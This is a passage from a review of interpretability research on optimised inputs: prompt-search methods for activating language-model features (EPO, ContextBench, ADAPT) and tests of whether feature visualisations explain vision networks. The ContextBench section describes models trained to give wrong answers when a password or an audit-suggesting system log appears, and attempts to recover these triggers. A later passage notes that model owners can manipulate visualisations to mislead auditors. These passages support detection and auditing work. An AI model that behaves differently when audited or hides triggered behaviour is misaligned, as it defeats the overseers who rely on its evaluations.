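| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 5.60 | 3.86 |
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 | 6.29 | 2.45 |

The preferred prompt changes at λ ≈ 0.66. The best value differs from feature to feature, and nobody knows it in advance, so EPO searches with several values at once:

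1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and give each of the eight places in the population its own λ, from 0.1 to 10.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to find the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and swap one token in each copy.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies to get their activations and cross-entropies.
5. For each λ, keep the copy with the highest score. The same copy can fill several places.
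6. Repeat from step 2 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, pick a random λ, keep only the best prompt for it and delete the others.

The restarts in step 6 help the search leave local maxima. At the end, the researcher can choose among prompts ranging from fluent text with moderate activations to gibberish with very high activations.

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. In one test, they searched for text that makes "dog" the most likely next word. The objective was the logit for "dog" minus the highest other logit. They rejected every prompt that contained "dog", because the search otherwise tended to repeat the word. The prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" put "dog" ahead by 0.97, with a cross-entropy of about 4.5. The largest lead, 4.62, came from a jumble of words and symbols with a cross-entropy of about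 9.8.

### Optimised prompts and dataset examples

The neuron in the table above, in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, responds to phrases that introduce examples. Over 60 runs, EPO found "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", as well as misspellings such as "exmaple". It also found combinations such as "ie for example", which activated the neuron more strongly than ordinary phrases. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron detects several phrases and responds more strongly when more of them are present. Writers rarely put these phrases together, so a dataset search is unlikely to reveal this pattern.

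At a cross-entropy of about 4, the optimised prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the 64 passages that activated the neuron most among 500 million tokens of the Pile. The difference was larger without a limit on cross-entropy.

The advantage doesn't hold for every target. Thompson and colleagues also looked for text whose activations pointed along random directions in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. They chose 50 directions in each of seven layers. EPO reached higher values than a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile, but the dataset search did slightly better when they kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6.

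Dataset search takes a lot of computation because the model must run on a large dataset, but a single pass can collect examples for thousands of features. Each EPO run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, so EPO takes less computation than dataset search only when a researcher wants to study a few features.

One run may also not be enough. The highest activation of the "example" neuron varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across the 60 runs. Below an activation of about 5, many unrelated prompts also activate this neuron, so a run that ended in that range could have suggested a different function. For a neuron in layer 3, even the prompts that produced the highest activations had no clear theme. They included words for components, numbered list items and the word "depending".

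Thompson and colleagues tested which tokens in a prompt matter by trying 32 replacements for each one and recording how far the neuron's activation fell. In three of their examples, a neuron in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones. This check is useful for any optimised prompt, because some tokens may be left over from the random start and have no effect on the activation.

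### ContextBench

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) built *ContextBench*, a benchmark for methods that look for fluent, activating text. It began with 102 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They chose latents that differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. The benchmark now has 205 latents, including some from Llama 3.1 8B, but the detailed results cover the original 102.

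They also added two variants of EPO:

- **EPO-Assist** shows the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds. GPT-4o looks for a common pattern and writes new prompts, some of which replace members of the population.
- **EPO-Inpainting** keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations every 15 rounds, along with a random selection of the others. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides, then rewrites the rest.

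Graham and colleagues compared the strongest prompts whose cross-entropy was between 3 and 9. Standard EPO reached a higher activation than the top dataset examples for about 96% of latents. It also beat GPT-4o alone for 97%, although GPT-4o had seen those examples and a description of the latent. EPO-Inpainting beat standard EPO for 60% of latents, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.5% to 69.6%. EPO-Assist beat it for 57%, but its advantage is less certain because the interval, 47.4% to 66.3%, includes 50%.

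The study also reports average activations, scaled so that the strongest dataset example for each latent should score 1. But one dataset example scored 35, which suggests that the scaling failed for at least some latents. The averages are therefore hard to interpret. The win rates are more reliable, because scaling two activations by the same positive number doesn't change which is higher.

The upper limit on cross-entropy, 9, is generous. It corresponds to a typical token probability of about 1 in 8,000 and is far above the Pile's average for short passages, so a win in this range doesn't guarantee that the prompt reads naturally.

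Optimisation corrected some misleading impressions from the dataset. For one latent, the top examples suggested a feature for recent celebrities, but EPO and its variants found text mentioning famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. Another latent responded mostly to the number "1", which GPT-4o missed because it followed a misleading automatic description.

A second task was to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that the model would predict a different word later on. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the target was "rash", in the sense of hasty. EPO succeeded by mentioning shingles, which made the medical sense of "rash" likely. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO put the target word into the sentence in eight, and EPO-Assist did so in two. These prompts all raise the objective, but they reveal little about how the model interprets the story.

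The third task shows a limit of changing one token at a time. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions incorrectly whenever a password appeared in the prompt. They then optimised prompts to make the wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, but neither ever recovered a password of two or three tokens. If half a password has no effect on the answers, no single swap raises the objective, so the search gets no guidance towards the full password.

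Thompson and colleagues describe a similar trap for ordinary words made of two tokens. Changing either token alone makes the text less fluent without raising the activation, even if changing both would improve the prompt.

A better objective can help. Another of the benchmark's models gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. Optimising for wrong answers never recovered this kind of trigger. Graham and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect the trigger from the model's activations, then optimised prompts to maximise the activations along the classifier's direction. The resulting prompts were much closer to real triggers and produced wrong answers nearly every time. But training the classifier required examples of the trigger, so this method wouldn't work for a trigger nobody knew about.

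### How ADAPT searches

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) focuses on the risk of getting stuck. Its method combines GCG's swaps with beam search, which builds text from left to right. A beam search keeps a fixed number of prompts, extends each with several likely next tokens, and retains only the best results. Beam search needs no gradients, but it can't revise a token it has already chosen.

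Appending tokens is also a poor way to activate an SAE latent. ADAPT measures the latent at the last token, so appending a token changes where the latent is measured. If a latent responds only to the word "foo", a search that always appends tokens may end with "foo foo foo", when improving the words before a single "foo" would work better. ADAPT's beam search therefore also inserts tokens in the middle.

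The method works as follows:

1. Run three independent beam searches from single-token prompts, and keep the best ten prompts overall. Each search forms its own group.
2. In each of 25 rounds, choose one of two kinds of change with equal probability. One is a gradient-guided swap, as in GCG. The other draws a replacement from the tokens that the language model itself considers likely at that position.
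3. Compute the activation of each altered prompt and subtract a fluency penalty that starts small and grows in later rounds.
4. Reserve two places for the best prompts in each group. Give the remaining places to the prompts that improved most on their group's previous best, with a limit on how many any group can take.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally return the prompt with the highest activation.

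When survivors are chosen from a single population, slightly altered copies of an early leader can soon fill every place, and the search loses prompts that might have improved more slowly but eventually scored higher. ADAPT addresses this by reserving places for each group, even if its prompts are temporarily behind.

### Tests on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and BEAST (a method based on beam search) on 486 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. Like Graham and colleagues, they chose latents that varied in how often they were active, how many words activated them and how local their activations were. Each cell gives the share of latents for which the row's method reached a higher activation than the column's.

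| | GCG | BEAST | EPO | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% | |
| GCG | | 56.4% | 63.2% | 29.6% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | | 50.2% | 12.8% |
| EPO | 36.8% | 49.8% | | 21.4% |

GCG did better than BEAST in early layers but slightly worse in the last ones. ADAPT matched or exceeded every other method's average in all six layers, which supports the idea that beam search and gradient-guided swaps fail on different latents.

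EPO scored low in Cardoso and colleagues' comparison but beat GCG for 92% of latents in ContextBench. The two studies compared the methods differently. ContextBench counted only prompts within its fluency range, which excluded most of GCG's, while Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency. They also ran GCG on six separate prompts and kept the best result, while EPO spread its six places across different fluency penalties. In ContextBench, GCG improved only one prompt at a time.

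EPO also had 50 rounds in this test, compared with 150 in ContextBench and 300 in its original study. The results are good evidence that ADAPT reaches high activations with a small budget, but they don't show that EPO is worse at finding fluent prompts or that it would still trail ADAPT if it ran for longer.

### Why the searches get stuck

Cardoso and colleagues tested on 50 latents how well the gradient predicts useful swaps. They took prompts from earlier GCG runs and generated 64 new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores. For comparison, they generated another 64 from the tokens to which the language model assigned high probability. They recorded which swaps raised the activation.

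Among the 1,024 tokens, those ranked near the top were hardly more likely to raise the activation than those near the bottom, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. When the researchers instead drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from better-ranked tokens. The estimate is therefore noisy but still useful, mainly because it sometimes finds an exceptionally good swap.

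The estimate also missed many improvements. Some of the helpful tokens the language model proposed were near the bottom of the gradient's ranking, and most of these were punctuation or formatting. This is a good reason to mix the two kinds of change, as ADAPT does.

The outcome of GCG also depends on the starting prompt. In a second experiment, Cardoso and colleagues ran it on 50 mostly difficult latents from the last three layers, three times from a prompt written by the language model and three times from a prompt of random tokens. The model-written prompt led to a higher activation in 62% of comparisons. Even from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed between runs by a fifth of the highest activation in the dataset.

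These were the two starting prompts with the highest and lowest average activations in the main test. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the start matters, but weaker evidence that model-written starts are generally better than random ones. Runs from the same start varied enough that a low activation after one run may be due to a failed search rather than a latent that is hard to activate.

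### Does fluency make prompts easier to interpret?

Thompson and colleagues argue that fluent text is only a small part of the space of possible prompts, so a search that doesn't penalise disfluent text will almost always end in gibberish. They think readable text is worth some loss of activation, because the purpose is for a person to understand the feature. Graham and colleagues add that fluent prompts are more likely to represent a general pattern in the inputs that activate a latent.

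Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency is necessary. They think the emphasis on it comes partly from work on making models produce forbidden outputs, where a prompt has to pass filters that block unusual text and many internal routes can lead to the same output. When the objective is the activation of one chosen latent, there is no filter, and the target is already specific. They tested two ways a fluency penalty might still help.

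**Guiding the search.** A penalty could steer the search away from local maxima in gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues added the cross-entropy penalty to GCG, with λ between 0.3 and 9, again on the 50 difficult latents. Stronger penalties lowered the activations, so the penalty made the search worse, at least in this form. ADAPT avoids most of this problem by applying its penalty late.

Three raters, including one of the researchers, compared prompts for 60 latents without knowing which method had produced them. The methods were GCG, GCG with a penalty (λ = 1) and ADAPT. The raters saw an explanation of each latent and its top dataset examples, then scored each prompt from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the examples). GCG's scores were about the same with and without the penalty, and ADAPT's were significantly higher.

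For GCG's prompts, activation correlated with the ratings at r = 0.645, which accounts for about 42% of the variation in ratings. Prompts that activated a latent more strongly than any dataset example were mostly easy to interpret, even without a fluency penalty. At lower activations, the relationship was less clear. The correlation may be higher than for typical latents, because the researchers had added ten latents that the optimised prompts activated more strongly than any dataset example did.

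This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it counts against the idea that fluency is necessary. It doesn't settle how useful fluency can be, because ADAPT, which had the best ratings, uses a fluency penalty in its later rounds. The test with raters also included only one penalty strength for GCG, λ = 1, and its effect depends on the size of the activations. At that strength, lowering the cross-entropy from 8 to 4 is worth 4 points, which is almost as much as an activation of 5 but hardly matters next to an activation of 100. Activations in Gemma 2 2B tend to be larger in later layers, where most of the rated latents came from, so the penalty may have been too weak to make much difference.

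The raters' task also differed from the one Thompson and colleagues have in mind. The raters already knew what each latent was supposed to detect, so they could recognise the pattern in a messy prompt. Someone with only the prompt might need more readable text to discover it. The scale allowed at most 4 points for a clear pattern that differed from the dataset examples, although finding such patterns is one of the main reasons to optimise prompts.

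Low cross-entropy matches people's judgements of fluency reasonably well. When Graham and colleagues asked five people to rate 80 sentences for fluency, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with low cross-entropy. But repeating a word can also produce very low cross-entropy, and even in a fluent sentence it can be hard to tell which part activates the latent. The evidence favours raising the activation first and adding a fluency penalty later, as ADAPT does, when the goal is to identify the pattern that a latent responds to most strongly.

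### Activating two latents with one prompt

As with images, maximising the sum of two activations can produce an input that activates only one of them. ADAPT's extension to pairs of latents uses a different way to combine them:

(f_i(t)^0.1 + f_j(t)^0.1)^10

where f_i(t) and f_j(t) are the activations of the two latents for prompt t. The small exponent makes the first bit of activation in each latent count far more than further increases. Activations of 10 and 0 give a score of 10, while 4.5 and 4.5 give 4,608, even though their sum is lower.

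Cardoso and colleagues tried this on a few latents in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent responds to text about Marvel's superhero films and another to descriptions of magnets. The prompt optimised for both contained "Stark magnet", which combines Tony Stark, a character in the films, with magnets. Pairing the Marvel latent with one that responds to words such as "bit" and "little" produced a prompt that ended "Avengers is bits".

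The method worked best when one latent responded to a single token and the other to a whole passage. Two latents that each require a different word at the last position may have no prompt that activates both. Because the searches often get stuck, a failed run can't show whether such a prompt exists.

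## Do optimised inputs explain ordinary behaviour?

An optimised image shows what activates a unit very strongly, but most of the inputs a network receives activate the unit much less. To find out whether such images also help to explain the response to ordinary photographs, researchers can show them to people and ask for predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the utility of an explanation as the resulting gain in accuracy:

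P(correct prediction | with the explanation) − P(correct prediction | without it)

By this measure, a realistic picture of a dog has no utility if it doesn't help anyone predict when the unit is active.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of this kind on units inside a network. They used GoogLeNet and generated images for single channels with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Each trial had three steps:

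1. The participant saw reference images that activated the channel very strongly, alongside others that activated it very weakly.
2. Two new photographs appeared. One was among the photographs that activated the channel most, and the other was among those that activated it least.
3. The participant chose the photograph that activated the channel more, rated their confidence and then learned the answer.

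The ten participants were right 82% of the time when the references were optimised images and 92% of the time when the references were photographs. With photographs, they were also more confident in their correct answers and gave them 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without any references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The optimised images therefore helped people by about 30 percentage points in this task, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 participants, gave the same overall result. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Photographs were more helpful even for channels that the researchers had picked because their visualisations were easy to interpret.

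When participants saw only one strongly activating reference, accuracy fell to 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. Many publications show a single optimised image per unit, so the 65% figure may be a better guide to how much their readers learn.

If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 82% then corresponds to knowing the answer in 64% of trials, an accuracy of 92% to knowing it in 84%, and an accuracy of 65% to knowing it in only 30%.

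The design also gave photographs an advantage. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' ears, and most photographs of dogs' ears also contain grass. A participant who wrongly concludes that the channel detects grass will still tend to choose the right photograph, because the strongly activating one probably contains grass too. An optimised image might show only the ears, which would show the cause more accurately but give the participant fewer clues. The test therefore shows that photographs are better for predicting which other photographs activate a channel, but not that they are better for finding out why.

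### Covering part of a photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) describes a test in which such correlations would be less useful. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered. One copy's square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other's where it kept the activation as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

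In the example with dogs' ears, one copy might hide the ears and the other some grass. Someone who believes that the unit detects grass would now choose the wrong copy.

The experiment tested five conditions, with 50 online participants in each. Apart from the group with no references, everyone saw nine reference images.

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised images | 67% |
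| Strongly activating photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |

Every kind of reference helped significantly compared with none, but no kind was significantly better than another. If optimised images isolate causes better than photographs do, that advantage didn't help people in this task.

Accuracy was already 60% without references because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have been right about 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. With the optimised images, people did only about 4 percentage points better than these simple rules, which ignore the unit.

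Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants. However, a square of fixed size may cover only part of the important feature or cover several features at once, and participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. A small gain could therefore reflect both how hard the copies were to tell apart and how little the references explained.

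The visualisation method also matters. In a similar test by Fel and colleagues, people did better with images made by MACO than with images made by the older Fourier method. The 2021 result is therefore good evidence about the method from *Feature Visualization*, but weaker evidence about optimised images in general.

### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on a much larger scale. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people about 767 units in nine networks. About 76,000 of the responses passed all their quality checks.

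With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Optimised images were less helpful for every network tested with them. The researchers made none for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to visualise such networks.

People did substantially better with optimised images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from a standard one. This fits the finding that people recognise more metamers from adversarially trained networks. But photographs still helped far more than either set of optimised images.

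The optimised images tended to be less helpful for networks that classified ImageNet more accurately. This may mean that units in newer networks are harder to understand, but the visualisation method could also be responsible, since researchers had developed it mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but otherwise left the method unchanged. The helpfulness of photographs didn't depend on a network's accuracy, which suggests that the method explains at least some of the decline.

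In all these trials, the two photographs came from the extremes of the whole dataset. The researchers therefore repeated the test with less extreme photographs on two networks, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and one trained with CLIP's method. At the first level of difficulty, they drew the photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. The references stayed the same.

Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised images as references. It also fell sharply with photographs, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers used only photographs as references at those levels because people had already done poorly with optimised images.

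A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do, so it is far from typical. If optimised images can't help people recognise even these photographs, they reveal very little about how the unit responds to most inputs. This is the most direct evidence that optimised images explain only extreme behaviour, although it comes from two networks with the same architecture and one visualisation method.

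The test might be unfair if moderate activations had a different cause from the highest ones. The researchers checked and found that each unit's activations formed a single smooth distribution, with no separate peak at the top. This makes a sharp change of behaviour less likely but doesn't rule out a mixture of causes. If cats usually produce high activations and cars moderate ones, the two ranges can overlap enough to look like one. The references would then show only cats, and people couldn't predict the response to cars. For someone trying to understand the unit, that would be a failure of the explanation, not of the test.

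### Ratings measure something different

Newer methods produce clearer images, but researchers have often tested them by asking people for ratings or descriptions. In one part of the VITAL study by Görgün and colleagues, participants saw an image optimised for an internal unit and rated how well it matched the photographs that activated the unit most. VITAL's images received many more high ratings than MACO's.

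Such a rating shows that the optimised image and the photographs have something visible in common. It doesn't show that the image would help someone who had no photographs, or that it would help more than the photographs themselves. VITAL uses such photographs as references, so a good match is partly a result of the method. Görgün and colleagues also ran a choice test modelled on Fel and colleagues' protocol, and VITAL did best there too.

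The ratings of optimised text for language models have the same limitation, because the raters judged how clear a pattern was and did not predict activations for new text.

### Showing optimised images to animals

Neuroscientists have tested optimised images on real neurons. In an artificial network, the program computes a unit's activation directly, so we know that the optimised image activates the unit. For a real neuron, researchers can optimise an image on a model of the neuron, but the model may be wrong.

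The experiment therefore has an extra stage:

1. Record the neurons' responses while an animal looks at many images.
2. Train a network to predict these responses.
3. Optimise an image to maximise the network's prediction for one neuron.
4. Show the image to the animal and record the same neuron again.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) used a predictive model to optimise images that would excite neurons in the visual cortex of mice. These images generally activated the neurons more strongly than control images did. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) studied V4, a visual area of the brain, in macaque monkeys. Their images activated many of the recorded sites more strongly than natural images had. They also tried to activate one site while keeping its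 neighbours quiet, and partly succeeded.

These results are better evidence than a high predicted activation, because the network had to make a correct prediction about an unfamiliar image. The TRIBE v2 study did not include this test.

The recordings show that a model can find images that activate a neuron more strongly than ordinary images do. But they didn't test whether a person who looks at such an image can predict how the neuron will respond to an ordinary scene, which is the kind of prediction the experiments with human participants measured.

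### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for a test that needs no human participants. They reasoned that if an image optimised for the class "cat" shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do.

They tested this on GoogLeNet (also known as Inception-V1) with images that maximised its class scores. They chose classes instead of internal units because we know what each class output should respond to. For example, the "cat" output should respond to cats, but nobody can be sure what a unit in the middle of the network should respond to.

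For each layer, they measured how similar its activations were for three kinds of pair:

- **Two photographs of the same class.** This is the most similarity that a good visualisation could be expected to reach.
- **Two photographs of different classes.** This is the similarity between unrelated images.
- **A photograph and an optimised image of the same class.** This is the result of interest.

The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations from lowest to highest and ignores their exact sizes. The researchers then rescaled the result:

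(s_optimised − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

For example, if the three correlations are 0.30 for the same class, 0.20 for different classes and 0.21 for the optimised image, the score is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. A score of 1 means the optimised image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other. A score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of another class are.

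Comparing every pair of photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computation, so the researchers used ten random classes with ten optimised images each and computed only some of the correlations.

The score was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, so in the middle of the network, an image optimised for "cat" was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizza were. The score rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

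A low score in the earliest layers is unsurprising, because these layers detect edges and colours, and two photographs of cats may share hardly more edges than a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in such details. They are more concerned about low scores in some later layers, where other researchers have described units that respond to parts of objects.

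They also tested whether the optimised images scored badly only because they differ from the training data. For this they used photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these datasets still resembled each other more than optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, although optimised images may be much further from the training data than either of these datasets is.

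### What the layer check can miss

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. Their result supports a more limited conclusion, because a low score can have other causes.

The check compares activations position by position, so it is sensitive to where things are in the image as well as what they are. Suppose a layer has four positions and one channel, which responds to cats' ears. Two photographs have an ear at the second position, so both have the activations 0, 1, 0, 0 and their correlation is 1. An optimised image with an ear at the fourth position has the activations 0, 0, 0, 1, so its correlation with each photograph is −0.33, even though the channel detects an ear in all three images.

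Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, which lowers the same-class similarity used for comparison. But ImageNet photographs tend to have the main object near the centre, while optimised images often fill the frame with repeated fragments. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing images would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

Photographs of one class also share things that don't affect the class score. If most photographs of cats were taken indoors, they will activate many units that respond to furniture. An image that isolated the causes of the "cat" score would leave out the furniture, so it would be less similar to the photographs. This explanation is less convincing for similarity scores near 0, because the image should still activate the units that respond to the cat.

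A high score can also be misleading. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. An optimised image of a realistic cow on grass would pass the check, even though the unit doesn't respond to the cow. They therefore present passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for a visualisation to be correct.

### Newer methods and the same comparison

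The check covered one network and the method from *Feature Visualization*, and later methods may do better. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a similar comparison for a method that alters a photograph to strengthen a chosen feature. The researchers altered each photograph over 100 steps to raise the score of its own class, then correlated the altered photograph's activations in each layer with those of other photographs of that class. They left out the original photograph, whose correlation with the altered version would have been high in any case.

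Some of the altered images were more similar to the photographs of their class than those photographs were to each other. This can happen because a typical example can be closer to every member of a group than the members are to one another. For example, 0 is 1 away from both −1 and 1, which are 2 apart.

This result is much better than the one for optimised images in GoogLeNet, partly because the method starts from a photograph. An unaltered photograph already matches its class as well as other photographs do, so the method would pass the check even if it changed nothing. Only the similarity beyond that level is informative, because it must come from the optimisation.

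VITAL has a similar advantage because of its reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues compared the activations that images of five dog breeds produced in a network's second-to-last layer, though they didn't use the full layer check in their main experiments. On a two-dimensional map of these activations, VITAL's images fell in the middle of the real photographs of the correct breeds. Images made with the Fourier method landed on a single point, away from all the real photographs.

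Images from a third method, DeepInversion, also fell among the correct breeds, although people would find it hard to recognise a dog in them. A network can therefore represent an image much as it represents photographs, even when the image explains little to a person, as with metamers.

In the same study, a ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to 99.9% of VITAL's images, but only 29% of MACO's and 21% of those made with the Fourier method, even though MACO and the Fourier method both maximise the class score. Fel and colleagues had reported a much higher figure for MACO in one comparison, so the results seem to depend heavily on the network and the settings.

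*Sparks of Explainability* uses a related measure, the plausibility score, which is the distance between an optimised image and real images of its class in the network's intermediate layers. It warns that methods with a learned image prior will inevitably score better, because the prior forces their images to look natural.

### Different functions with the same extremes

Even a perfect optimiser can find only the inputs that make a unit's activation highest or lowest. Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing these inputs doesn't guarantee a good prediction of the unit's activation for any other input.

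A unit with a single input x between 0 and 1 might have its lowest activation at 0 and its highest at 1. The functions x and x¹⁰ both fit this description, but at x = 0.8 the first gives 0.80 and the second 0.11. Someone who knows only the extremes can't tell which function the unit computes.

The table adds two functions of the kind used in the proof.

| | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.8 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
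| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 |
| x¹⁰ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 1 |
| ReLU(2x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At x = 0.5, the third function is at its minimum and the fourth at its maximum, so any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Someone who knows only the range can always predict 0.5 and never be wrong by more than 0.5. In the worst case, then, seeing the most and least activating inputs is no better than knowing the range.

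A small network can compute either of the last two functions exactly, because each needs only one ReLU. An image has many more input values, but the same problem can occur along the straight line from the least activating image to the most activating one.

The theorem covers neural networks in general, including trained ones. It also covers functions that never fall as their inputs rise, like all four in the table, so knowing that a function has this property doesn't help. With two inputs, the extremes aren't always enough to determine even a weighted sum plus a constant. For example, x1 and 1 − x2 both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

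A limit on how steeply the function can change does help. If the slope can't exceed 1, the only function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 is x itself. With a looser limit, the extremes may not even show whether the activation at another point is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Adversarially trained networks tend to change less steeply, which might make their visualisations more reliable, but nobody has shown that their slopes are low enough for the guarantee to apply.

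### Why people can still do better than chance

Participants who saw optimised images in Borowski and colleagues' experiment were right 82% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that a unit's extremes don't guarantee how it behaves elsewhere, because another unit could have the same extremes and behave very differently on other inputs. The theorem doesn't show that training often produces such units.

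People also make assumptions that the theorem leaves out. Someone who sees an optimised image full of dogs' ears will expect a photograph with one ear to activate the unit more than a photograph without any. This is a sensible guess if the activation usually rises as an input becomes more like the optimised image. The theorem shows that the guess can be wrong, but it was often right for extreme photographs in the experiment.

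The theorem also concerns the largest error over all possible inputs, most of which look like noise and will never occur in practice. A unit could behave predictably on every photograph and still break the guarantee because of one strange image. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed the worst case, and they leave open how often training produces units that mislead people.

They also looked for signs that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units in GoogLeNet, they started from strongly activating photographs, optimised them further and measured how much the gradient's direction changed between steps. If a unit's activation were a weighted sum of the pixels, this direction would never change. Units whose gradients turned less at the start tended to be easier for people to predict in the earlier experiments, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and human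 accuracy.

We would expect this from the theory, but the relationship weakened when the researchers included all 512 steps. A second measure of simplicity, how far the whole optimisation strayed from a straight line, had no significant relationship with accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

The photographs that activate a unit most are also extreme inputs, and Geirhos and colleagues note that their argument applies to these too, so the theorem doesn't favour dataset search over optimisation. Two units can share their five or ten most activating photographs but respond differently to almost all the others. Examples from many levels of activation would reveal such differences. These can come from a dataset search or from methods that generate images at several chosen levels, such as the distribution-based method of Zhou and colleagues.

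### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. A visualisation full of dogs' ears is a good reason to suspect that a unit detects ears, but testing this requires other evidence, such as the unit's response to photographs in which the ears are covered.

The distinction matters most when a developer wants an outside body to approve its model. Whoever controls a network's weights can alter its visualisations with little effect on its accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues therefore conclude that an outside auditor, such as a regulator, can't rely on feature visualisations of a model it didn't train. They manipulated the networks deliberately, so their experiments don't show that ordinary training produces misleading images of this kind.

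They also recommend always combining visualisations with other methods, including dataset examples, but add that people can manipulate dataset examples too. Showing both kinds of image may not be enough even when nobody has manipulated the network. In the test with covered photographs, people who saw five photographs and four optimised images did no better than those who saw only one kind. Combining methods is more useful when a researcher takes an idea from one method and tests it with another, as in the experiments on the concept vector for "car".
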